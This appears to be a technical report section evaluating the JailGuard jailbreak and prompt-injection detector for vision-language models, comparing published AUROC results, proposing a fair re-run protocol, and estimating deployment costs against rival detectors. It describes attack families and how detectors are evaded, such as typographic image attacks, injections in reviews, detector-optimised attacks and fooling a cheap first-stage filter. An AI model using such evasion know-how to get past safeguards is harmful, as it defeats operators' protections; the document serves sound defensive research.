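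An operator can apply several thresholds to the same divergence score. For example, it might log inputs above a threshold calibrated to a 5% false-positive rate, send those above a 1% threshold to a second detector, and block only those above a 0.1% threshold. The 0.1% threshold needs by far the largest calibration sample. JailGuard also needs a separate rule for inputs where the model refuses all eight mutated queries, because the divergence score is not meaningful in that case. Sending these inputs to the second detector would avoid blocking a harmless user solely because the model wrongly refused every query.

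## Results when the detector is re-run on other models and benchmarks

Choosing a better threshold helps only if attacks tend to get higher divergence scores than harmless inputs. AUROC measures this tendency across all values of θ, so it shows whether recalibration could rescue a detector that does badly at its default setting. A single measured pair of rates limits what the AUROC can be:

TPR × (1 − FPR) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − FPR × (1 − TPR).

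JailGuard's original image results (88.25% recall at a 20.7% false positive rate) imply an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.98. In later tests, AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.86.

### AUROC in later studies

In *JailDAM*, Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran JailGuard with a 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who developed MTK, ran JailGuard with LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat. Both groups used the general benchmark MM-Vet for harmless inputs and took attacks from the same three sources. MM-SafetyBench and FigStep put harmful content into images, often as text. JailBreakV-28K combines 20,000 text jailbreaks with 8,000 image attacks.

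| Study | Model | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV-28K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nian and colleagues | MiniGPT-4-Vicuna-13B | 0.471 | 0.518 | 0.803 |
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.533 | 0.522 | 0.586 |
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues | Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.750 | 0.855 | 0.823 |

No threshold would make the detector useful on LLaVA as tested. With an AUROC of 0.533, it could catch at most 56% of attacks at an FPR of 5%, and probably far fewer. If the scores of attacks and harmless inputs follow bell curves of equal width,

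TPR = Φ( Φ⁻¹(FPR) + √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This gives a recall of about 6%, barely more than the share of harmless inputs flagged. On Qwen-VL-Chat, the same formula gives 24% to 44%, so calibration could produce a working detector there, though one that misses most attacks at that FPR.

The *SelfGuard* paper reports the same MiniGPT-4 figures for JailGuard. They match to four decimal places, as do the figures for the nine other detectors in the table, so Jing and colleagues probably copied them instead of running JailGuard again. The two papers should count as one test.

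JailGuard's AUROC of 0.803 on JailBreakV-28K in that test is doubtful. All three benchmarks share the same 218 harmless inputs, so the AUROC for all 528 attacks together should equal the average of the three benchmark values, weighted by the number of attacks. Recall rates elsewhere in *JailDAM* fit a split of 328, 50 and 150 attacks. With those weights, the average matches the reported overall AUROC to within 0.0001 for six of the ten detectors. For JailGuard the average is 0.569, but *JailDAM* reports 0.477, which would be right if JailGuard had scored about 0.477 on JailBreakV-28K instead of 0.803. One of the published numbers must be wrong or come from a different run, and the paper does not show which.

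Sampling error is too small to explain the main differences. The margin of error for an AUROC is about 0.05 with a few hundred inputs of each kind, and about 0.09 with the 50 FigStep attacks.

### A test with Gemini

Azov and colleagues ran JailGuard with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a newer commercial model, to compare it with their own detector, SALLIE. They used eight variants per input and kept JailGuard's rule for unanimous refusals and its default values of θ. They also asked the same Gemini model directly whether each input was an attack, which takes one query instead of eight.

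| Inputs | Number | Flagged by JailGuard | Flagged by Gemini as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text jailbreaks (StrongREJECT) | 313 | 88% | 96% |
| Text prompt injections | 600 | 20% | 92% |
| Image jailbreaks (FigStep) | 200 | 39% | 62% |
| Image prompt injections | 446 | 56% | 25% |
| Harmless text | 600 | 8% | 0% |
| Harmless images | 460 | 13% | 0% |

The judge did better than the detector on everything except prompt injections in images. Some of its advantage on other injections may come from the application's own instructions, which Azov and colleagues included in the judge's prompt when there were any. Even so, an operator who can run eight extra queries per input should first test how well one direct question to the model works.

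JailGuard caught 7% of text injections into yes-or-no reading questions, 23% of those into hotel reviews and 29% of those into general instructions.

Some of these misses may have been harmless. JailGuard passes an input when the answers to its variants agree, which can happen because Gemini ignores the injected instruction in every variant or because it follows the instruction in every variant. The attack works only in the second case, but the published error rates count both as misses.

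The test does not include an AUROC for JailGuard. At one threshold, JailGuard caught 39% of FigStep attacks and flagged 13% of harmless images, which is compatible with any AUROC from 0.34 to 0.92. Raising the threshold θ to reduce false positives could not increase the share of attacks caught and might lower it.

### Failed attacks and unanimous refusals

Unlike JailGuard's own dataset, the benchmarks include attacks that fail. Nian and colleagues measured how often several undefended models refused the benchmark attacks, using GPT-4o mini to recognise refusals. Jing and colleagues added Qwen3-VL-8B.

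| Model | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV-28K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | 14% | 18% | 40% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 28% | 52% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 64% | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53% | 50% | – |

These rates understate the share of failed attacks, because an answer that is not a refusal may still contain nothing harmful.

Refused attacks can lower JailGuard's AUROC sharply if a study leaves out the rule for unanimous refusals. An attack that draws eight similar refusals then scores below almost every harmless input. Let u be the share of attacks for which the model refuses all eight variants, and a the AUROC on the remaining attacks. If the model never refuses every variant of a harmless input, then

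AUROC without the rule ≈ (1 − u) × a,

AUROC with the rule ≈ u + (1 − u) × a.

Leaving out the rule therefore lowers the AUROC by u. If LLaVA-1.6 refused all eight variants for 28% of the MM-SafetyBench attacks, restoring the rule would raise its AUROC from 0.533 to about 0.81. The 28% is only illustrative because it comes from the older LLaVA-1.5, with a single query per attack.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe the KL divergence as the anomaly score and do not mention the refusal rule. They probably left the rule out, which could account for much of the poor result on LLaVA. The omission could have had only a limited effect on Qwen-VL-Chat, because an AUROC of 0.855 on FigStep is possible without the rule only if the model unanimously refused at most about 15% of those attacks.

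The rule cannot explain every poor result, because Azov and colleagues kept it and JailGuard still missed 61% of FigStep attacks.

### Differences between models

The comparison between LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat best isolates the effect of the model, because both were tested with the same benchmarks, harmless inputs and mutator settings. Changing the model raised the AUROC by 0.22 on MM-SafetyBench, 0.33 on FigStep and 0.24 on JailBreakV-28K.

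One possible reason is that LLaVA gives less consistent answers to harmless questions. JailGuard has a higher false positive rate on LLaVA for harmless inputs that resemble harmful ones, which fits this explanation, although refusals could also have caused the higher rate. Another possible reason is that LLaVA responds consistently to more of the attacks, either always refusing or always complying. The study does not report the divergence scores or refusal rates needed to decide between these explanations.

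A change of model is a less convincing explanation for the near-chance AUROC that Nian and colleagues found with MiniGPT-4 on two benchmarks, because Zhang and colleagues also used MiniGPT-4 in JailGuard's original image test. The size or version of the model may have differed, but the inputs and the implementation are more likely causes.

### Typographic attacks and harmless images

Lettering often stays legible after a mild blur or a reduction in colours, so a typographic attack may work on most variants. This probably explains some of the missed attacks, but JailGuard can detect typographic attacks in some settings. It caught 353 of the 400 image attacks in its original test, 200 of which were typographic, so it must have caught at least 153 of those. On Qwen-VL-Chat, its best AUROC was on FigStep, whose images consist of lettering.

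The later studies tested JailGuard on attacks of this kind but not on adversarial noise, which is probably more fragile. Nian and colleagues explicitly chose structure-based attacks. Jing and colleagues tested their own detector and two others on noise attacks, but did not test JailGuard on them. The later results therefore provide little evidence about how well JailGuard protects an operator against noise attacks.

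The results also depend on the choice of harmless images. Both AUROC studies replaced JailGuard's original harmless images with MM-Vet, whose questions combine several skills, such as reading text and reasoning about it. In the Gemini test, JailGuard flagged 20% of MM-Vet inputs, the highest rate among the three harmless image sets. JailGuard may therefore look worse on MM-Vet than it would on simpler traffic.

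A test by Jing and colleagues shows how much the choice of comparison data can change an AUROC. They paired FigStep attacks, with altered fonts and colours and partial masking, first with MM-Vet and then with XSTest questions turned into images in the same style as the attacks.

| Detector | AUROC against MM-Vet | AUROC against harmless text images |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect-7B | 0.810 | 0.170 |
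| HiddenDetect-13B | 0.967 | 0.592 |
| JailDAM | 0.826 | 0.545 |
| SelfGuard | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Three of the four detectors had apparently relied partly on whether an image contained text. JailGuard was not in this experiment, but matched images might raise its false positives, because rotating a harmless page of text can change the model's answer just as rotating an attack can.

### How each study ran JailGuard

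Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used JailGuard's published probabilities on both of their models, although its developers advise tuning the mutators for each model. They also altered both the image and the written question in each variant, whereas JailGuard's default policy applies one mutator per variant. Changing both could increase disagreement between the answers to harmless inputs.

Tuning would probably help, but it is hard to estimate how much. In JailGuard's original image test, switching from the default mixture to greyscale alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points. If other models respond similarly, changing the mutator alone could not raise AUROC from 0.53 to above 0.80. But they may respond differently, since newer models vary widely in which image changes affect their answers.

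*JailDAM*'s formula averages the distance between the answer to the original input and the answers to altered inputs, whereas JailGuard takes the largest divergence among the altered inputs' answers. The formula may be only a simplified description, but if Nian and colleagues implemented it as written, they tested a detector other than JailGuard. They do not state how many variants or which mutators they used.

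Results also differ widely between laboratories for detectors that don't compare answers. The table shows two detectors that both groups tested. Both ran HiddenDetect on 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.6.

| Detector and benchmark | AUROC in Nian and colleagues | AUROC in Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect, MM-SafetyBench | 0.827 | 0.968 |
| HiddenDetect, FigStep | 0.577 | 0.877 |
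| JailDAM, MM-SafetyBench | 0.947 | 0.612 |
| JailDAM, FigStep | 0.961 | 0.671 |

JailDAM did very well when its developers tested it and poorly when MTK's developers did. JailGuard shows the same pattern, and all three groups that re-ran it were presenting a competing detector, so they had more incentive to tune their own method carefully than to spend time on JailGuard. Azov and colleagues, for instance, recalibrated several other detectors on their validation data but not JailGuard. In their own test, JailGuard's developers had more incentive to tune JailGuard carefully.

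The later studies are good evidence that the published settings do not transfer reliably to other models. They are weaker evidence that the method itself fails, because none of them combined tuned mutators, a calibrated threshold and attacks known to work on the model being tested.

### Designing a fair re-run

A neutral test should use the model the operator plans to deploy. None of the three groups ran JailGuard on a model released in 2026, although Azov and colleagues tested SALLIE on Gemma-4. Results on LLaVA or MiniGPT-4 are a poor guide to results on current models, which read text in images better and may refuse more of these attacks.

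The tester could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the data into three parts, for tuning the mutators, setting θ and measuring the result. Keep some attack methods out of the first two parts, so that the final test includes unfamiliar attacks.
2. Send each attack to the unprotected model several times and have a judge read the answers. Label the attack as successful, refused or otherwise failed, and report recall separately for each group. Recall on successful attacks matters most, because the model has already stopped the others.
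3. Match the harmless inputs to the attacks. Typographic attacks need harmless questions in the same lettering, and prompt injections need the same documents without the injected instruction. For noise attacks, use photographs with random noise of equal strength. Add a sample of ordinary traffic as a separate group.
4. Choose the target FPR before looking at any attack results, and set θ on ordinary harmless inputs from the second part of the data.
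5. Run the complete detector, including the rule for unanimous refusals. Report AUROC with and without this rule, giving unanimously refused inputs the highest score when the rule applies.
6. Give every competing detector the same tuning data and the same target FPR. Include a single direct question to the model as a baseline.

About 400 successful attacks would keep the margin of error on recall to five percentage points or less. With 1,000 harmless inputs for calibration and 1,000 for testing, the final run would need 19,200 queries at eight variants per input. Tuning and labelling the attacks would require more queries. If the tester stores every answer, anyone can later try another divergence score, refusal list or threshold without querying the model again.

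## Latency, token and memory costs in deployment

An operator runs an evaluation once, but a deployed detector sends new variants for every input. The extra queries take computing time and memory, and users may have to wait for them to finish.

### Cost per input

Without a detector, the model reads each input once and writes one answer. If the input is I tokens long, including any system prompt and image, and the answer is A tokens long, the cost is

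c = I × p_in + A × p_out,

where p_in and p_out are the prices of one input token and one output token. With a detector, the cost becomes

C = N × c_v + s + (1 − F) × c.

Here c_v is the cost of one variant query, s is the cost of scoring the answers, and F is the share of inputs that the detector blocks. If a variant costs as much as an ordinary query and scoring is free, an input that passes a detector with eight variants costs nine times as much as it would without the detector. Blocking an input saves little because the variants have already run. At JailGuard's published rates for image inputs, if 1% of inputs are attacks, the average cost per input is still 8.8 times the original.

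Scoring with word vectors takes almost no computation, but grouping eight answers by entailment takes 14 to 56 further checks. Mutation can also add computation. JailGuard's default text mixture translates about two of every eight variants into another language and back, which takes about four translations per prompt.

The table gives the cost of a million inputs at illustrative prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Each input has 200 text tokens and 1,000 image tokens, and each full answer has 300 tokens. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that scoring is free and the detector blocks nothing.

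| Arrangement | Cost per million inputs | Multiple of the cost without a detector |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | $2,700 | 1.0 |
| Eight variants | $24,300 | 9.0 |
| Four variants | $13,500 | 5.0 |
| Eight variants, answers cut to 50 tokens | $14,300 | 5.3 |
| Eight variants, sent to a model at a tenth of the price | $4,860 | 1.8 |
| Eight variants for only 20% of inputs | $7,020 | 2.6 |
| Seven variants compared with the real answer | $21,600 | 8.0 |
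| One direct question asking whether the input is an attack | $4,200 | 1.6 |

The last row assumes a 150-token instruction and a 30-token verdict. The sixth row leaves out the cost of choosing which inputs to check.

With eight full variants, the detector adds $21,600. If one in 1,000 inputs is an attack and the detector matches JailGuard's published recall on images, that is about $24 for each attack caught.

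Reasoning models cost more because providers commonly charge for their intermediate steps as output. With 2,000 reasoning tokens per query, the million inputs would cost $12,700 without a detector and $114,300 with eight variants. Turning reasoning off only for the variants would reduce the total to $34,300. However, the model would then answer the variants in a different mode from the user's original query, and an attack might fail in one mode and work in the other. An operator who does this should measure the detector's recall on attacks that work with reasoning on.

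### How long the user waits

Sending the variants in parallel takes as many tokens as sending them in sequence, but the wait is much shorter. If variant i takes t_i seconds, the detector needs

t_1 + t_2 + … + t_N

seconds in sequence, and only

max(t_1, t_2, …, t_N)

seconds in parallel, plus the time for scoring in both cases.

Most chatbots stream their answers, showing each word as the model writes it. A detector that compares whole answers prevents this, because it cannot classify a query until the model has finished answering every mutated version of it. Showing the user the answer to the original query before then could reveal harmful content that the detector would have blocked.

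Suppose a model needs 0.5 seconds to produce its first token and then writes 50 tokens a second. The table shows when the user would see a 300-token answer, ignoring scoring time and any slowdown from the extra load.

| Arrangement | First words appear | Answer is complete |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0.5 s | 6.5 s |
| Eight variants in sequence, then the answer | 52.5 s | 58.5 s |
| Eight variants in parallel, then the answer | 7.0 s | 13.0 s |
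| Eight variants and the answer all in parallel | 6.5 s | 6.5 s |
| Eight 50-token variants in parallel, then the answer | 2.0 s | 8.0 s |
| Eight 50-token variants and the full answer all in parallel | 1.5 s | 6.5 s |

Generating the real answer alongside the answers to the variants, and withholding it until the verdict, avoids nearly all of the extra time to a complete answer. The model also generates answers to inputs that the detector then blocks, but even if JailGuard blocks 21% of inputs, this increases total computation by only about 2%. Generating the answer early is therefore usually a good choice when waiting time matters.

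With 2,000 reasoning tokens per query, the first words would appear after 40.5 seconds without a detector. They would appear after 87 seconds if eight full variants ran in parallel before the original query, and after 46.5 seconds if the variants and the original query all ran at the same time.

Parallel queries also make slow responses more common. If each query has an independent 5% chance of being unusually slow, at least one of eight will be slow 34% of the time. Reasoning models may make this worse, since some variants can lead to much longer reasoning than others. An operator should measure the 95th or 99th percentile of waiting time as well as the median. A time limit can cap the wait, but the operator must then decide how to handle missing answers. If the detector ignores them, an attacker could try to slow down the variants that would have exposed the attack.

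### Published timings

Zhang and colleagues report that one variant took 1–2 seconds and used 450 paid tokens on average. For eight variants, they estimate 3,600–4,000 tokens, or about $0.01 at GPT-3.5 prices, which comes to about $10,000 for a million inputs. They also give 1–2 seconds as the time to check a whole prompt, but this assumes that the server processes all eight variants in one batch. Based on their figures, processing the variants one after another would take 8–16 seconds.

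When Azov and colleagues re-ran JailGuard with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the eight answers took a median of about 12.9 seconds, or 1.6 seconds per answer. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' timing if the queries ran one after another, but Azov and colleagues do not say whether they did. Longer answers or network delays could also explain the difference, and Azov and colleagues warn that their timings for different detectors come from different serving environments. An operator can reasonably treat 1–2 seconds as what good batching might achieve and 13 seconds as what a simple implementation might take.

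Running time does not always rise in proportion to the number of queries. Chen and colleagues timed SmoothLLM on Llama 2 with ten extra queries per prompt. A set of harmless prompts took 394 seconds without a defence and 1,568 seconds with SmoothLLM, about four times as long. If every extra query had taken as long as the original, the total would have been 4,334 seconds. Batching or shorter answers may explain the difference.

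Latency also depends on how busy the server is. A server that completes 90 queries a second can answer 90 users a second without a detector, but only ten if each input needs eight variants and a final answer. Above ten users a second, requests queue and latency rises above what was measured on an idle machine. Operators who use a paid API may also reach the provider's limit on requests per minute sooner.

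### Memory and caching

Batching the variants shortens the wait but uses more memory. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations on MiniGPT-4, one image and its instruction added 0.49 GB to the 15.68 GB that the model occupied. Eight variants added 3.95 GB, or 25.2% of the model's memory.

Those figures are for one user. If memory use grows in proportion to the number of users, ten simultaneous users would need about 21 GB without a detector and 55 GB with one. Many graphics processors could hold 21 GB on their own but not 55 GB.

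Much of this memory holds the model's key–value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so that the model does not have to recompute them for each new word. For a standard transformer, the cache needs

2 × layers × key–value heads × head size × bytes per number

for each token. A model with 32 layers, eight key–value heads, a head size of 128 and two bytes per number needs 131,072 bytes per token. Eight variants of 1,500 tokens each, counting both input and answer, would need about 1.6 GB. Adding 2,000 reasoning tokens to each would raise this to 3.7 GB.

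Many servers also keep these results between queries. If a new request starts with the same tokens as an earlier one, the server can reuse the stored results for those tokens, which is called prefix caching. Reuse has to stop at the first difference because each token's results depend on all the tokens before it.

Image mutations therefore lose most of the benefit of caching. Blurring or rotating a photograph changes the image tokens, so the server has to process each altered image and any text that follows it. The server can still reuse a system prompt placed before the image. With a 3,000-token prompt and eight variants, this avoids processing up to 24,000 tokens. Requests that arrive simultaneously may not benefit if the server has not yet cached the prompt.

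Text mutations often leave the beginning of a prompt unchanged. For example, JailGuard's random-insertion mutator makes its first change to a long prompt after 200 characters on average, so the server can reuse its computation for the original prompt up to about that point. Translation usually changes the prompt from its first words.

An operator might send several unaltered copies of a query to check how much the model's answers vary without mutation. Caching works best for these copies because they are identical, so the server has to read the input only once and most of the computation goes to generating the answers.

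### Making the variants cheaper

Shortening the answers is the simplest change, but it saves less for images than for text. In the worked example, cutting each variant's answer from 300 tokens to 50 nearly halves the variant's cost. Reading the input then makes up 83% of the remaining cost, so even with one-word answers the detector would still add more than $9,600 per million inputs.

A refusal usually begins in the first sentence, so 50 tokens should often be enough to identify one. Limiting answers to the same length might also reduce JailGuard's false positives when one correct reply is longer than the others. However, averaged embeddings are less stable for short texts, and a model may open with a warning and then comply. An operator who shortens the answers would need to recalibrate θ and measure recall again.

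Using a smaller model for the variants could save more. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a small model such as GPT-3 produce the variants' answers through speculative decoding. In standard speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them, keeping those that fit its own predictions. This preserves the large model's behaviour, so the detector should work as before. The large model still has to process every variant, so the method mainly reduces latency.

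Using the small model's answers directly saves more, but the detector then measures the small model's behavior instead of the large model's. An attack built for the large model might not work on the small one. If the small model refuses every variant, JailGuard's rule for unanimous refusals catches the attack, but if it gives eight similar harmless answers, the attack passes and reaches the large model. A small model with weak safety training might instead comply with every variant, and the attack would also pass because the answers agree.

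Zhang and colleagues warn that a small model's lack of safety training or capability may make detection worse, but they do not say whether false positives or missed attacks would increase. False positives could well rise, since Qwen3-VL-8B changed its answers to harmless image questions far more often than GPT-5.5 did in Jung and colleagues' tests. An operator who uses a small model should expect more disagreement on harmless inputs and calibrate the threshold on that model's own answers.

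Reusing a variant's answer saves one query in nine, but the user then gets an answer to an altered question. SmoothLLM returns such an answer. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SmoothLLM lowered scores on a set of school mathematics problems from 0.81 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.49 to 0.15 for Mistral 7B. This is a severe test because changing a character in a mathematics problem can change a number, but ordinary users also ask questions that involve numbers.

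A better way to save the same query is to include the unaltered input among the eight. The detector compares the model's answer to this input with its answers to seven variants, and if the input passes, the user sees that answer. The model can also generate this answer in parallel with the others. However, the detector has one fewer altered copy to compare, and θ needs recalibrating because unaltered inputs may produce a different pattern of answers.

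### A cheap first check

Most harmless inputs need no variants if a fast detector can clear them first. If the first check sends a fraction f of inputs on to a second detector that uses N variants, the expected number of variant queries per input is

f × N, where f = π × TPR₁ + (1 − π) × FPR₁.

TPR₁ and FPR₁ are the first check's rates, and π is the share of inputs that are attacks. If the operator blocks only inputs that both detectors flag, and their errors are independent, the combined rates are

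TPR = TPR₁ × TPR₂ and FPR = FPR₁ × FPR₂.

SelfGuard uses CLIP, a separate model that converts images and text into comparable vectors, so it needs no access to the model it protects. It is fast enough for the first check. Jing and colleagues report that it takes 0.058 seconds per input on one NVIDIA 4090 graphics processor. Their full defence, which adds a safety instruction to suspicious prompts before passing them to the model, takes 0.832 seconds.

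They also report SelfGuard's precision and recall at five thresholds. These figures are consistent with a test of 218 attacks and 218 harmless inputs, so precision can be converted into a false positive rate. The table combines SelfGuard's results at four of the thresholds with JailGuard's published image rates, assuming that errors are independent and that 1% of inputs are attacks.

| First check | Attacks sent on | Harmless inputs sent on | Variant queries per input | Combined recall | Combined FPR |
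|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, JailGuard alone | 100% | 100% | 8.0 | 88.3% | 20.7% |
| SelfGuard at 0.35 | 100% | 17.4% | 1.5 | 88.3% | 3.6% |
| SelfGuard at 0.40 | 98.2% | 13.8% | 1.2 | 86.6% | 2.8% |
| SelfGuard at 0.45 | 91.7% | 5.5% | 0.5 | 81.0% | 1.1% |
| SelfGuard at 0.50 | 68.8% | 0.9% | 0.1 | 60.7% | 0.2% |

At a threshold of 0.35, the first check would remove more than four-fifths of the variant queries without missing any attacks that JailGuard would catch. About 82% of inputs would also avoid the wait for variants.

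However, the table gives reason to doubt that the second stage is worth adding. SelfGuard alone at 0.45 catches more attacks than JailGuard alone, with about a quarter of the false positives and no extra queries to the model. Adding JailGuard lowers the FPR from 5.5% to 1.1%, but it also lowers recall from 91.7% to 81.0%. This is worthwhile only if avoiding those false positives justifies missing another tenth of the attacks.

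An operator could instead use JailGuard only for uncertain cases, passing inputs that score below 0.35, blocking those above 0.50 and testing the rest with eight variants. Under the same assumptions, this would catch 96.3% of attacks at an FPR of 4.3%, with an average of 1.3 variant queries per input. That is more attacks than either detector would catch alone at those settings, except for SelfGuard at a threshold low enough to flag at least 14% of harmless inputs.

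The weakest assumption here is that the two detectors' errors are independent. Depending on how much those errors overlap, the combined FPR with SelfGuard at 0.45 could be as high as 5.5%, and recall could be between 80.0% and 88.3%. The two sets of rates also come from different data. SelfGuard flagged 20% of harmless inputs when the questions were unusual, so the number of variant queries would depend heavily on what users ask.

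An attacker would only have to fool the first check, as with a filter that exempts harmless-looking inputs. The operator could look for such attacks by sending a random sample of cleared inputs to the second detector. At N = 8, a 2% sample adds about 0.16 queries per input.

### Detectors that do not compare answers

Some alternative detectors don't use query variants. Azov and colleagues tested several on the same inputs as JailGuard. The table pools their jailbreak and prompt-injection results, with recall calculated from the published error rates where necessary. Each pair of figures gives the result for text first, then for images.

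| Detector | Access needed | Time per input | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard, eight variants | Answers only | 12.9 s overall | 8%, 13% | 43%, 51% |
| Direct question to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Answers only | One API call | 0%, 0% | 93%, 36% |
| Direct question to GPT-4.1 Mini | Answers only | One API call | 0%, 0.2% | 97%, 74% |
| HiddenDetect | Hidden states | 0.08 s, 0.42 s | 2%, 0% | 48%, 6% |
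| SALLIE on Gemma-3 | Hidden states | 0.22 s, 1.2 s | 6%, 0% | 77%, 71% |
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5 | Hidden states | 0.71 s, 2.0 s | 0.5%, 11% | 66%, 100% |

SALLIE's image timings exclude image encoding, so actual latency would be higher. JailGuard ran without calibration, unlike SALLIE and HiddenDetect.

GPT-4.1 Mini had lower rates of both kinds of error than JailGuard on text and images, and it used one query instead of eight. This strengthens the case for trying a direct question first. However, the test was small: even with no false positives in 600 harmless texts, the true false positive rate could still be about 0.6%.

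An operator who buys access to a closed model cannot read its hidden states. Azov and colleagues suggest running SALLIE on a small open model in front of the closed one, but they have not tested this. SALLIE's stored examples take up 10.7 GB for Gemma-3, 7.0 GB for Phi-3.5 and 3.3 GB for SmolVLM2. All requests share these files, so this memory does not grow with the number of users, unlike the memory used for query variants.

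Compressing the stored examples can reduce both memory use and the time needed to search them. For images on Gemma-3, compression cut storage from 10.4 GB to about 0.3 GB and search time from about one second to less than 0.05 seconds, with nearly the same validation performance.

Two other text detectors use the probabilities that the model assigns to its first few output tokens. One of them, Free Jailbreak Detection, uses only the first token. It places a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" before the prompt and flags the input if the model's confidence in its most likely first token is low. Chen and colleagues, who developed the method, found that the instruction raised confidence more for harmless prompts than for jailbreaks.

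The detector also recalculates the probabilities at a different temperature, and this can change which of two inputs looks more suspicious. In one of the paper's examples, three possible tokens have raw scores of 10, 9 and 1 for one input and 10, 8 and 8 for another. At a temperature of 1, the top token has a probability of 0.73 for the first input and 0.79 for the second. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.62 and 0.58, so the order reverses.

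Free Jailbreak Detection adds almost no computation, because it uses the first token's probabilities, which the model calculates anyway. The test that took 394 seconds without a defence took 396 seconds with it. Against the AutoDAN attack, its AUROC was 0.96 on Llama 2 7B and 0.80 on Vicuna 7B. If the scores for attacks and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 5% false positive rate would catch about 79% of these attacks on Llama 2 but only 32% on Vicuna. When an attacker with full access to Vicuna optimised the attack against the detector, AUROC fell to 0.48.

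Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the first five output tokens to detect attacks in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*. For each position, their detector records the negative logarithms of the 50 highest token probabilities. A small classifier, a support vector machine, then uses these 250 numbers to label the input as an attack or harmless. For Llama 2, they trained it on 200 attacks and 400 harmless inputs. This training requires labelled attacks, whereas JailGuard can run without training a classifier.

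Both methods can work with a closed model if its interface returns enough token probabilities. Chen and colleagues tested theirs on GPT-3.5, and Candogan and colleagues adapted theirs to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, which do not return all token probabilities. An operator should check that the chosen model still offers these probabilities and, if the model reasons before answering, that they apply to the visible answer.

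SafeProbing, a detector by Zhao and colleagues, checks the answer while the model is writing it. At randomly chosen points, it temporarily adds the words "Note that this is" and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". If the probability is high enough, the system stops the answer and returns a refusal. The method needs token probabilities, and its main version runs the checks on a fine-tuned copy of the model, which takes additional computation.

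Across seven kinds of jailbreak, SafeProbing raised the share of safe outputs from 31% to 95% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 12% to 98% on Mistral 7B. It refused 18 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts on Qwen and 11 on Mistral. RobustAligned, which removes random parts of the input and checks the model's responses, refused 165 on Qwen and 193 on Mistral.

SafeProbing could also preserve streaming, with a small delay. Zhao and colleagues normally run a check at an average of 20% of generated tokens. Checking at 5% produced safe outputs for 82–93% of prompts from three attacks on Qwen, compared with 88–96% at 20%. A single check at the end reduced this to 29–62%. An operator could hold back the most recent 20 or 30 tokens while the checks run, so the user would see less of a harmful answer before the system stopped it.

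Providers can also train classifiers to screen inputs and outputs, as Anthropic does with its Constitutional Classifiers. An operator whose provider does this should test JailGuard with the provider's filter on, because the eight extra queries are worthwhile only if they catch attacks that the filter misses.
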